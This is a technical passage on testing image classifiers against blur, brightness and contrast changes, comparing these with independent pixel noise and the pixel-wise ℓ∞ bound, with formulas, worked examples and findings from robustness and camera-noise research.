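# Testing image classifiers against blur, brightness and contrast changes, compared with independent pixel noise

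## What a robustness test assumes about pixels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "7", "cat" or "stop sign". Most are neural networks that learned from labelled examples. Such a network can score well on clean test photographs and still fail when the camera shakes, the light fades or the sensor adds grain, even though a person could easily name the object. Robustness testing measures how reliably the labels stay correct under changes like these. Many tests let each pixel change independently of its neighbours, but blur and shifts in brightness or contrast change many pixels together, in a pattern determined by a few numbers.

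A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. A grey image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value in $[0,1]$, with 0 for black and 1 for full brightness. Images in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, are grey and measure 28 × 28 pixels, so $d = 784$. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, measure 32 × 32 pixels, so $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$. The classifier is a function $f$ that takes any such list and returns one label from a fixed set.

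A perturbation is a change that turns $x$ into a new image $x'$ and should leave the correct label $y$ unchanged. The classifier passes on $x'$ if $f(x') = y$. If it fails, $x'$ is a counterexample. But if a 7 is blurred so heavily that nobody can read it, a wrong answer from the classifier is no evidence of a fault. The formulas below don't ensure that the label still applies, so the test designer has to do so by keeping the changes small or plausible enough.

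### Threat models

A test's assumptions are called a threat model, a term from computer security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. Bad light and camera shake involve no adversary, so their threat model only needs to specify which changed images the test allows and whether the tester samples from them at random or looks for the worst.

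Two threat models dominate the field. The first is independent pixel noise, usually Gaussian:

$$x'_i = x_i + \sigma n_i, \qquad n_i \sim N(0,1) \text{ separately for each } i.$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. At $\sigma = 0.1$, about two thirds of the pixel values move by less than 0.1, and roughly one in twenty moves by more than 0.2. The tester then clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. The noise roughly imitates the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

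The second is the pixel-wise bound:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The formula requires only that no pixel value change by more than $\varepsilon$. The set of images that meet this condition is called an $\ell_\infty$ ball, because the $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is the size of its largest entry. It is a $d$-dimensional cube with side $2\varepsilon$, centred on the original image. Testers nearly always consider the worst case, in which the classifier passes on an image only if no point in the cube fools it.

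The usual justification for the bound goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. Later tests have used larger bounds. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, reports results at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.03. Some later tests stay near the original bound, such as *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which tests classifiers on images drawn from financial data and goes no higher than 1/255.

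### Average case and worst case

Write $A(x)$ for the set of changed images that a threat model allows. Average-case accuracy is the share of correct answers when the tester samples from $A(x)$. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right for every member of $A(x)$:

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\Pr_{x' \sim A(x)}(f(x') = y)\big], \qquad \text{worst} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]\Big].$$

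The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 if it does not, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over test images.

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a test has ten equally likely settings, and the classifier gets each image wrong under exactly one of them. Average-case accuracy is then 90%, but worst-case accuracy is zero because the classifier gets no image right under all ten settings.

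The same example exposes a trap in the notation. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, contrast their average-case measure with adversarial robustness, which they write as $\min_{\delta} \Pr(f(x+\delta) = y)$ over small changes $\delta$. Read literally, that formula looks for one change that does the most harm across the whole test set. In the ten-setting example it returns 90%, since no single setting is worse than any other. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst case inside the average, so that each image gets its own worst change:

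$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Attacks and proofs work image by image, so "worst-case accuracy" normally means this per-image version. Anyone reading a published figure should still check the order.

Carlini and colleagues say that estimating the average takes only a few hundred or a few thousand samples. The worst case can't be estimated this way. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish that system from one that never fails. In practice, testers use counterexamples found by a search to set an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and verification, a mathematical proof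 that no allowed change to a given image alters the answer, to set a lower bound. A search that finds no counterexamples doesn't prove that none exist, because a better search might have found one.

How much a rare failure matters depends on the purpose of the test. The average is probably the right measure for a photo-sorting app, but probably not for a camera that guides an aircraft.

### Two meanings of "independent"

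People describe both standard threat models as letting pixels change independently, and they mean different things by it.

Gaussian pixel noise is drawn independently for each pixel, so knowing the noise at one pixel doesn't help predict the noise at the next. The pixel-wise bound involves no random draws. It sets a range for each pixel, and that range stays the same however the other pixels change. An attacker can choose any pattern within those ranges, including a very regular one.

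*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* gives a small example, using whole numbers where an image would have values in $[0,1]$. The input is $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the first entry can range over $[0.5, 1.5]$, the second over $[1.5, 2.5]$, and so on. Adding 0.5 to every entry is a brightness shift, and the result, $(1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5)$, is at a corner of the allowed box. The paper also applies an echo filter to $(1, 2, 3, 4)$, which replaces each entry with the entry to its left plus half the entry to its right, counting anything beyond the ends as zero. The result, $(1, 2.5, 4, 3)$, is outside the box because the third entry has changed by 1, which is more than $\varepsilon$.

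Independent pixel noise almost never produces a uniform brightness shift. With Gaussian noise on a 784-pixel digit, the chance that all pixels move in the same direction is $2^{-783}$, or roughly $10^{-236}$, whatever the value of $\sigma$. A uniform shift of 8/255 is within the standard pixel-wise bound, but a test with sampled pixel noise will practically never include it. A uniform shift of 9/255 exceeds the bound too, so neither kind of test covers it.

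A uniform shift is not the most damaging pattern in the cube either. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the worst one for a single linear unit, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. The sum rises most if each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the rise is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. If a coin toss decides whether each input moves by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, the change in the sum averages zero, and its typical size is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ for weights of equal magnitude. With 784 pixels, the worst pattern therefore changes the sum 28 times as much as a typical random one, although both move every pixel by $\varepsilon$.

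Their experiments on MNIST support the same conclusion. They attacked a neural network by moving each pixel value by $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in the direction that raised the loss, and it misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. Training on images with random $\pm\varepsilon$ noise at each pixel barely helped (86.2% errors), and training on noise drawn evenly from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ gave 90.4%. Training on attacked images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later mapped the loss inside such cubes by starting searches from many random points. Even on the straight line between two of the peaks they found, the loss stayed considerably higher than at a random point, so random points in the cube are a poor guide to its worst ones.

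Published terms sometimes obscure the distinction between independent and coordinated pixel changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, call their pixel-wise bound "white noise", an engineering term for uncorrelated random noise. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, call the same kind of set "independent perturbations" and give brightness fluctuations as an example, although a change in overall brightness shifts all the pixels together. These labels don't affect the mathematics in either paper. But a reader who takes "robust to white noise" literally will underestimate what such a proof covers, because it also includes every patterned change within the bound. The reader may also overestimate how large those changes are. In the runway experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the "white noise"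 limit stops at 0.002, while the separate brightness test goes up to 0.02, ten times as high.

### Perturbation families

For blur, brightness and contrast, the tester defines the allowed set differently, as a perturbation family. This family consists of all the images $T(x; \theta)$ that come from $x$ as the parameters $\theta$ vary over a chosen range. For a brightness shift, $\theta$ is the single number that the tester adds to every pixel value. For a blur, it might be the blur's width, or the length and direction of a camera movement.

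The changes in such a family are correlated, meaning that the change at one pixel depends on the changes at other pixels or on the content of the image. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) sets out twelve such transformations and divides them into two groups. Some, such as lighting changes, compute each new pixel value from the old value at the same position, while others compute it from a neighbourhood of pixels. Blur is in the second group, since it mixes each pixel with its neighbours using a small table of weights called the kernel. A kernel that averages three pixels in a row leaves a uniform grey wall unchanged, but it raises a black pixel beside a white area from 0 to 1/3, about ten times the usual $\varepsilon$ of 8/255.

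The pixel-wise bound can also be written as a family, $T(x; \delta) = x + \delta$, with one free parameter per pixel value, so it has many more parameters than blur or brightness changes. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* controls each of its perturbations with one variable between 0 and 1. The blur model in *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, has four parameters. Duong and colleagues let the entries of a kernel vary separately, which gives up to 25 variables for a 5 × 5 kernel and up to 81 for a 9 × 9 one. Their images have between 784 and 9,408 values, each of which would be a free parameter under the pixel-wise bound.

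The number of free parameters determines how much a tester can cover. With one parameter, a grid of 100 settings takes 100 runs of the classifier per image, and the worst result is usually a fair estimate of the worst case, unless the classifier fails only between grid points. Four parameters at the same resolution take 100 million runs. For the 784 free values of an MNIST digit, trying just two values per pixel would take about $10^{236}$ runs. The average and worst case are still different for a brightness shift, but a laptop can estimate both, which it can't do when every pixel varies independently.

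A transformation with few parameters can still change a pixel a lot. Blur, for example, can make a black pixel beside a white area much lighter. The images produced by varying the parameters form a curve or surface in the space of images. This curve or surface can extend far outside the cube, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a fixed amount.

### Where these tests came from

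The two kinds of test have separate histories. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates attacks on linear spam filters to 2004 and credits two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, with independently finding in 2013 how to use a model's own gradients to construct inputs that fool it. Szegedy's group called these inputs adversarial examples. Because these researchers had an attacker in mind, they focused on the worst case. They also needed a simple limit on the attacker, and used the pixel-wise bound.

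Corruption benchmarks began with the kinds of damage found in ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and applied 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity each. Their list includes Gaussian noise (which they link to low light), defocus blur, motion blur, brightness changes from daylight, and contrast changes from lighting and the object's colour. They had noticed that researchers used "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably, and they wanted to measure average performance on damage that no one had designed to fool a classifier. Researchers still mostly evaluate the two kinds of robustness separately. *RobustBench* has one leaderboard for the pixel-wise bound, one for a limit on the overall Euclidean size of the change, and one for common corruptions.

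Some software packages for testing classifiers, such as *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), include random pixel noise and worst-case attacks as well as contrast reduction and Gaussian blur. Blur and contrast reduction each have a single strength parameter, and *Foolbox* searches for the smallest value that changes the classifier's label.

The pixel-wise bound remains the default, especially where people want proofs. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), on models that control robots, calls it "the field-standard threat model". The organisers' example of a test case in a recent verification competition, reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), is one MNIST image with a threshold $\varepsilon$ and a time limit. The bound is the default partly because it is convenient.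 Verification tools accept a lower and an upper limit for each input, which the bound provides, whereas a blur must first be translated into that form. Carlini and colleagues defend the bound as a well-defined research problem but also call it "highly limited" as a picture of real threats.

Engineers testing for a particular camera tend to add their own families of image changes. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested a network that locates the runway during landing, and they included brightness and contrast because light varies on approach. The *veriFIRE* team trained a small network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's own blur model, so that a verification tool could analyze the blur that sensor produces.

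## Why independent pixel noise misses blur, brightness and contrast

In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding 0.2 to every pixel is a change of Euclidean length $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.2^2} = 20$. Gaussian pixel noise with standard deviation 0.2 has almost exactly the same length, because the squares of 10,000 independent draws average very close to 0.04. The two changes are equally strong by this measure, but a classifier computes weighted sums of pixels, and the two changes affect those sums very differently.

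The output of a unit that averages all the pixels rises by 0.2 under the shift. Under the noise, positive and negative values mostly cancel, so the average typically moves by $0.2/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.002$. In a unit that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, as a simple edge detector does, the shift cancels exactly and the output doesn't change, while the noise typically moves it by $0.2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$.

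For any unit with weights $w_i$, a brightness shift of size $b$ changes the output by $b\sum_i w_i$, and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes it by about $\sigma\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. When $b = \sigma$, the shift has between zero and $\sqrt{d} = 100$ times the effect of the noise, depending on the weights. For a unit that averages a 3 × 3 patch, the shift has three times the effect.

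The effects of contrast changes and blur depend on the image. Suppose the left half of an image has the value 0.25 and the right half 0.75. The table gives the effect of four changes, ignoring clipping and the outer borders. The contrast change moves every pixel four fifths of the way to mid-grey, and the blur averages each pixel with its left and right neighbours.

| Change | Length | Average of all pixels | Difference across the edge | Difference in a flat area |
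|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift of 0.2 | 20 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | about 20 | about ±0.002 | about ±0.28 | about ±0.28 |
| Contrast scaling by 0.2 | 20 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Three-pixel blur | 2.4 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |

The blur changes only the two columns beside the edge, so its length is small, but it reduces the step at the edge from 0.5 to 0.17. Gaussian noise of the same length would have a standard deviation of 0.024 and would typically change that step by 0.033, a tenth as much. The noise would also alter every flat area, which the blur does not.

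A real network has many units of both kinds, with nonlinear steps between them, so this arithmetic isn't enough to predict which test a particular network will fail. It does show that the result of one test can't be inferred from the other. For example, a classifier that only checks whether the mean brightness exceeds 0.5 is nearly immune to pixel noise but fails easily under a brightness shift. The opposite is true of a classifier that uses only differences between neighbouring pixels, since the shift leaves those differences unchanged and noise can easily alter them.

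### How long random noise has to be

The cancellation in the averaging unit is one case of a general result about decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the surface in the space of images where the classifier's label changes. If the boundary is flat, the shortest change that crosses it is perpendicular to it. This is the worst-case change, and its length is $\|r^*\|_2$. A random direction in $d$ dimensions is nearly parallel to any given flat surface, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each step moves towards it. Random noise must therefore be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case change to alter the label, or 100 times as long for 10,000 pixels.

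Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this and extend it to a mixed case they call semi-random noise. They draw $m$ directions at random and then look for the worst change that combines only those directions, which together form an $m$-dimensional subspace $S$. On average a share $m/d$ of the squared length of the perpendicular lies within $S$, so the shortest change in $S$ that alters the label satisfies

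$$\|r_S^*\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2.$$

Setting $m = 1$ gives random noise and $m = d$ gives the worst case. Because the length of the required change scales with $\sqrt{d/m}$, an attacker who controls only 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, needs a change ten times as long as the worst-case one.

The result holds with high probability over the random choice of subspace, and its precision depends on $m$. In the plotted setting, the constants that multiply $d/m$ under the square root lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once $m$ reaches about 250. The range is much wider at $m = 1$, because a single random direction may be almost parallel to the boundary.

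Real networks have curved boundaries, so the theorem needs a further condition. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. The smallest such ball must have a radius of at least $5d/m$ times the distance from the image to the boundary, and more when $m$ is small. For pure random noise on 10,000 pixels, this means at least 50,000 times the distance, so the boundary must be very nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues could not estimate the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices and found little bending except where the boundaries of several classes meet.

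They also tested the prediction on four networks of the time, two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet. For each network they took 1,000 images, drew a new subspace for each image, and searched it for the shortest change that altered the label. With $m/d$ between 1/4 and 1/100, the average length of these changes was within 10% of $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the worst-case distance.

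In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, then added Gaussian noise to the original images with the same mean and variance as the adversarial distortions. The classifiers' answers remained remarkably stable. Tabacof and Valle point out that independent noise discards the spatial arrangement of the distortion, but the distribution of its values also mattered. When they drew each pixel's noise independently from the actual values in the distortion, which include more extreme ones than a Gaussian does, the ImageNet network changed its answers more often.

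### When the noise is correlated

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to several other kinds of noise. One application is to rounding. Storing an image with 3 bits per value leaves eight levels. If these are evenly spaced, rounding changes a pixel by up to about 16/255, twice the common pixel-wise bound. Yet most of the ImageNet photographs rounded this way in the paper kept their label, much as the theory predicts if rounding errors behave like independent noise.

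More important here, they allow Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the table that records how the noise at each pixel varies with the noise at every other. If $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary at its nearest point, and $\Sigma$ is scaled so that the expected squared length of the noise is 1, then

$$\frac{\text{noise length needed}}{\text{worst-case distance}} \approx \frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2},$$

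up to constants that depend on how often the label has to change. The boundary need not be smooth, but it must stay close to a flat surface over the whole distance that the noise covers.

Independent noise has $\Sigma = I/d$, and the ratio is $\sqrt{d}$ again. A random brightness shift is also a Gaussian perturbation, with every entry of $\Sigma$ equal to $1/d$. Putting this into the formula gives

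$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2}{\left|\sum_i w_i\right|}.$$

For the averaging unit this equals 1, so the brightness shift is the worst-case change. For the unit that subtracts neighbours, the weights add up to zero, so no brightness shift is large enough to cross the boundary. The theory covers brightness, but it gives a useful number only if we already know how the boundary lies relative to the shift, which a noise test doesn't tell us.

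Franceschi and colleagues expect a ratio near $\sqrt{d}$ for a "typical" $w$, meaning one unrelated to the pattern of the noise. One of their experiments shows how this can fail. They added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs and predicted a ratio between half and twice $\sqrt{d}$. The measured averages mostly agreed, but rose above that range for photographs with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the network's boundary is not random with respect to them. In this case, that dependence made the network sturdier than predicted.

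Contrast and blur changes are even less likely to be random with respect to the boundary. Lowering contrast subtracts a fraction of the image itself, measured from a reference grey, and blurring subtracts its fine detail. The direction of the change therefore differs between photographs, and it consists of the edges and textures from which the classifier learned its weights. If the classifier relies on fine texture, blur will move the image towards the boundary much faster than a random change of the same length. But if the training photographs varied in sharpness and exposure, the classifier may have learned to ignore these directions, and then blur will do less harm than noise. The theorems measure distance along a fixed direction or within a fixed subspace, whereas the direction of a blur changes as it widens and coarser details begin to disappear.

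Fawzi and colleagues tried one subspace that was not random in their sense. They built it from shifted and rescaled copies of three printed words, with $d/m = 228$, and found an imperceptible combination that made the network label a photograph "pineapple". They take this as a sign that the theory roughly holds for subspaces whose statistics are close to random. That is plausible for hundreds of scattered words, but it is no reason to expect the same from a brightness shift, which has one direction, or from a blur, whose changes follow the edges of the photograph.

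### The same difference in spatial frequencies

Another way to compare the perturbations is to write the image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole frame to stripes one pixel wide. A pattern's spatial frequency is its number of waves per unit of distance. The pattern at frequency zero is uniform and represents the mean brightness. A pattern's power is its strength squared.

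Independent pixel noise, or white noise, has the same expected power at every frequency. In the 10,000-pixel image, the noise has a total power of 400, spread over 10,000 patterns at an average of 0.04 each. The brightness shift also has a power of 400, but all of it is at frequency zero, which sets the image's mean. On average, only one ten-thousandth of the noise's power changes the mean.

Photographs usually have most of their power at low frequencies, so white noise mainly buries fine detail. Blur removes fine detail. A three-pixel average multiplies a horizontal wave of angular frequency $\omega$ (in radians per pixel) by

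$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\omega}{3}.$$

Broad waves pass through almost unchanged, while stripes that repeat every three pixels vanish. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep a third of their strength, with light and dark swapped. The exact effects differ for wider or smoother kernels, but all weaken fine patterns more than the broadest patterns.

Blur can only rescale patterns already in the image, whereas noise adds new ones. Contrast scaling multiplies every frequency above zero by the same factor and may also change the image's mean brightness, depending on which grey level it scales around.

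Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard (2023), in *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions*, use this description to build an attack. They cut the brightness channel of an image into square blocks, convert each block into wave patterns, and multiply each frequency by a factor that is the same for every block. An optimizer chooses the factors so that the classifier fails while the image stays similar to the original. The results mostly look slightly blurred, darkened or brightened. A standard CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy on clean images misclassified every altered one. Their brightness change differs slightly from the uniform shift in the earlier example, because multiplying a block's mean leaves a black block black.

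Noise and blur both spoil fine, high-frequency detail, so a classifier that relies on coarse shapes could withstand both. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on noise helps against blur, because neither the frequencies nor the $\sqrt{d}$ result can settle it.

### Enlarging the pixel-wise bound

Cancellation affects random noise but not the pixel-wise bound, so a tester might raise $\varepsilon$ until the cube contains every blur and brightness change of interest. A classifier that is correct throughout that cube would then be correct for all of those changes.

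This reasoning is correct, but the larger cube also contains images to which the original label no longer applies. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it contains the 0.2 brightness shift. If an image shows a grey digit of value 0.7 on a background of 0.3, lowering the digit by 0.2 and raising the background by 0.2 leaves a uniform grey of 0.5 with no digit. The cube contains this blank image too, and misclassifying it is not a fault in the classifier.

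Blur requires a still larger cube. If an image has a white line one pixel wide on a black background, a five-pixel average across the line lowers its value from 1 to 0.2, so the cube needs an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.8 to include the blurred image. But once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, the cube around every image contains the uniform grey image with all values at 0.5. A classifier can give that image only one label, so on a test set with ten equally common classes, its worst-case accuracy cannot exceed 10%, however well it handles blur.

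If a cube of independent pixel changes contains the blurred versions of an image, a proof that the classifier is robust over the cube also covers those blurs, but for most images no such proof can exist. A counterexample from the cube is weak evidence that blur would fool the classifier, because it may look nothing like a blurred photograph. Verification tools that replace a blur with separate limits for each pixel have the same problem to a lesser degree, because those limits also allow images that blurring can't produce.

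At the usual $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the cube is small enough that the labels of most photographs stay correct. The 0.2 shift is more than six times $\varepsilon$, so it falls outside the cube. A classifier that passes throughout the cube might still cope well with larger patterned changes, but passing is not evidence that it does.

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) tests whether robustness to pixel-wise attacks carries over to rotations and small sideways shifts, which keep the label but can change individual pixels a lot. A CIFAR-10 network trained with pixel-wise attacks classified 84.9% of clean images correctly, and 53.0% under the stronger of two pixel-wise attacks. It classified only 18.5% of images correctly under every one of 300 combinations of rotation and shift, compared with 25.9% for an ordinary network.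 A network trained on rotated and shifted images reached 82.0% on this test but almost zero under the pixel-wise attacks. These figures don't carry over to blur or brightness, which the paper did not test, but they show that a network can be robust to small pixel-wise changes without being robust to other harmless changes.

### How independent is the noise of a real camera?

Independent pixel noise is only a rough model of the grain in a finished photograph. Most colour sensors record a single colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Neighbouring values therefore depend on some of the same measurements and share some of their noise.

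*Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (Song and Rodríguez Muñoz, 2026) shows the mechanism with a two-pixel example. The example starts with a row of independent noise values of variance 1 and replaces each value with the sum of itself and the previous one, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The variance is still 1, but adjacent results now have a correlation of 1/2 because they share an input. Results farther apart share no input and remain uncorrelated. The power of the new noise at frequency $\omega$ is $1 + \cos\omega$, which is twice the original power at the lowest frequency and zero at the highest.

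Jin, Facciolo and Morel (2020), in *A Review of an Old Dilemma*, added white noise with a standard deviation of 20, on a 0 to 255 scale, to simulated sensor data and then applied several demosaicing methods. With a neural-network method, the standard deviation of the noise rose to about 31 in overall brightness and fell to about 7 in the two colour-difference channels. The noise left in those two channels was strongly correlated from pixel to pixel. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) reports the same low-frequency colour noise. A test that adds separate noise to red, green and blue therefore puts too much of the noise into colour and too little into brightness.

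Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found similar results for phone cameras in *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis*. They compared noise before and after processing in the Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset, which contains matched clean and noisy photographs from five phones. Raw sensor noise showed little correlation even between adjacent pixels, but noise in the processed images showed a clear correlation, which they attribute to demosaicing. In their data, the correlation is close to zero beyond a distance of one pixel.

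Using the same collection, Lee, Son and Lee (2022), in *AP-BSN*, conclude that pixels must be at least five apart to minimize the dependence between their noise. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because a correlation can be small at two pixels and still take a few more to disappear. Park, Oh and Cho (2026), in *TM-BSN*, describe the correlated area around a pixel as diamond-shaped and attribute this to demosaicing, which gives nearby samples more weight.

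Even this short-range correlation affects denoising. Lee and colleagues work with networks that predict each pixel from its neighbours without using the pixel itself. If the noise is independent, the neighbours carry no information about the noise in that pixel, so the network can learn only the clean image. On real photographs, where the noise is correlated, such networks learned to reproduce the noise along with the picture.

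*CFA Bayer image sequence denoising and demosaicking chain* (2018) describes how colour correction, gamma correction and compression after demosaicing turn noise that was almost white at the sensor into coloured spots several pixels wide in dark areas. *Natural Steganography in JPEG Domain with a Linear Development Pipeline* (2020) traces dependencies within JPEG blocks to demosaicing and smoothing. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) reports noise correlations between colour channels in very noisy photographs of about 0.002 in raw files, 0.09 in PNG files and 0.5 in JPEG files. These figures don't show how far compression spreads noise across neighbouring pixels.

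Raw noise isn't always independent either. According to *CARD* (2025), real sensors often have spatially correlated noise, particularly those with a rolling shutter, which read out the image row by row. *CARD* introduces a dataset collected with such a camera because most denoising datasets assume independence.

Song and Rodríguez Muñoz give the most useful estimate of how far noise is correlated across pixels in phone photographs. They imitate camera noise by passing independent noise through a fitted kernel and then adjusting its strength to the brightness of each pixel. Without mixing between neighbouring pixels, the error in spatial correlation was nearly seven times as large as with their full 25 × 25 kernel. With a 3 × 3 kernel it was 46% larger, and with kernels of 5 × 5 and above it was no larger. A tester can therefore produce largely realistic grain at full resolution with a small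 kernel. Modelling the correlation probably matters less for classifiers that take small inputs, because shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 merges about 18 pixels into one along each side, well beyond the range of the correlation.

Sensor noise is still not a substitute for a brightness test. If a 5 × 5 kernel mixes the noise in the 10,000-pixel image and leaves the standard deviation at each pixel at 0.2, the typical change in the image's average can grow at most fivefold, from 0.002 to 0.01. The uniform shift changes that average by 0.2.

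## Writing blur, brightness and contrast as formulas

Before a photograph reaches a classifier, the lens focuses light from the scene and the sensor collects it while the shutter is open. The camera's image signal processor then turns the sensor readings into a viewable picture, and an encoder compresses it into a file.

Blur can begin at three of these stages (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026, *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*). Defocus comes from the lens and depends on the aperture, the focus setting and the distance to the object. Motion blur builds up while the shutter is open. The processor may also smooth the picture, often by the same amount everywhere. Brightness changes with daylight, exposure settings and the processor's tone curve, the function that converts measured light into pixel values. Contrast changes with haze in the scene and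 with the tone curve.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RawVLA*, a study of robot vision, write the steps after the lens as one nested formula:

$$\text{image} = Q(T(C(N(E(R))))).$$

From the inside out, $R$ is the raw sensor signal, $E$ scales it for exposure, $N$ adds sensor noise, $C$ corrects the colours, $T$ applies the tone curve and $Q$ rounds the result to a fixed number of levels. This is a simplification, because a typical camera also fills in missing colours and removes noise near the start, according to *Edit-aware RAW Reconstruction* (2025), and the sequence varies between manufacturers.

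Many benchmarks, including Hendrycks and Dietterich's, skip this chain and alter finished pictures. The basic formulas also work on finished pixel values between 0 and 1.

### Brightness, contrast and gamma

A brightness shift adds one number to every pixel value:

$$T(x; \beta) = x + \beta.$$

Contrast scaling multiplies each pixel's distance from a reference grey $\mu$ by a factor $\gamma$:

$$T(x; \gamma) = \mu + \gamma(x - \mu).$$

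A factor below 1 moves the values towards $\mu$, and a factor above 1 moves them away from it. At $\gamma = 0$ every pixel has the value $\mu$.

The choice of $\mu$ affects the image's brightness. The formula equals $\gamma x + (1-\gamma)\mu$, so changing the reference from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$ adds $(1-\gamma)(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$ to every pixel. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed mean pixel value of 0.2585. At $\gamma = 0.5$, this makes every pixel about 0.12 darker than scaling around mid-grey would. That difference is nearly four times the usual pixel-wise bound of 8/255, yet both tests could be labelled "contrast 0.5". If $\mu$ is the image's own mean, the average brightness stays the same, so a failure is easier to attribute to contrast.

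Gamma correction raises every value to a power:

$$T(x; p) = x^p.$$

The exponent $p$ is traditionally called gamma, but $\gamma$ already stands for the contrast factor here. Black and white don't change, and every tone between them gets lighter if $p < 1$ and darker if $p > 1$. Cameras apply a curve close to $x^{1/2.2}$ to the light they measure, which leaves more of the 256 levels for dark tones.

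### Blur as a weighted average

Applying a blur kernel $K$ to an image is called convolution:

$$(x * K)_{i,j} = \sum_{k,l} K_{k,l}\; x_{i+k,\,j+l}.$$

Here $k$ and $l$ count rows and columns from the centre of the kernel. Four kernels cover most tests:

- **Box:** each of the $n \times n$ weights is $1/n^2$.
- **Gaussian:** the weights are proportional to $e^{-(k^2+l^2)/2\sigma^2}$, so they fall off smoothly with distance. For a single row of three pixels and $\sigma = 0.5$, they are 0.1065, 0.787 and 0.1065.
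- **Defocus disc:** every pixel within a radius $r$ of the centre has the same weight, and all others have zero. This imitates the round patch of light that an out-of-focus point leaves on the sensor.
- **Motion line:** $L$ pixels along a line at angle $\varphi$ each have weight $1/L$. An object that crosses the frame at 500 pixels per second during an exposure of 1/50 second leaves a streak of 10 pixels.

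Brückner and Lomuscio (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, give these small kernels for motion at 45° and for sharpening:

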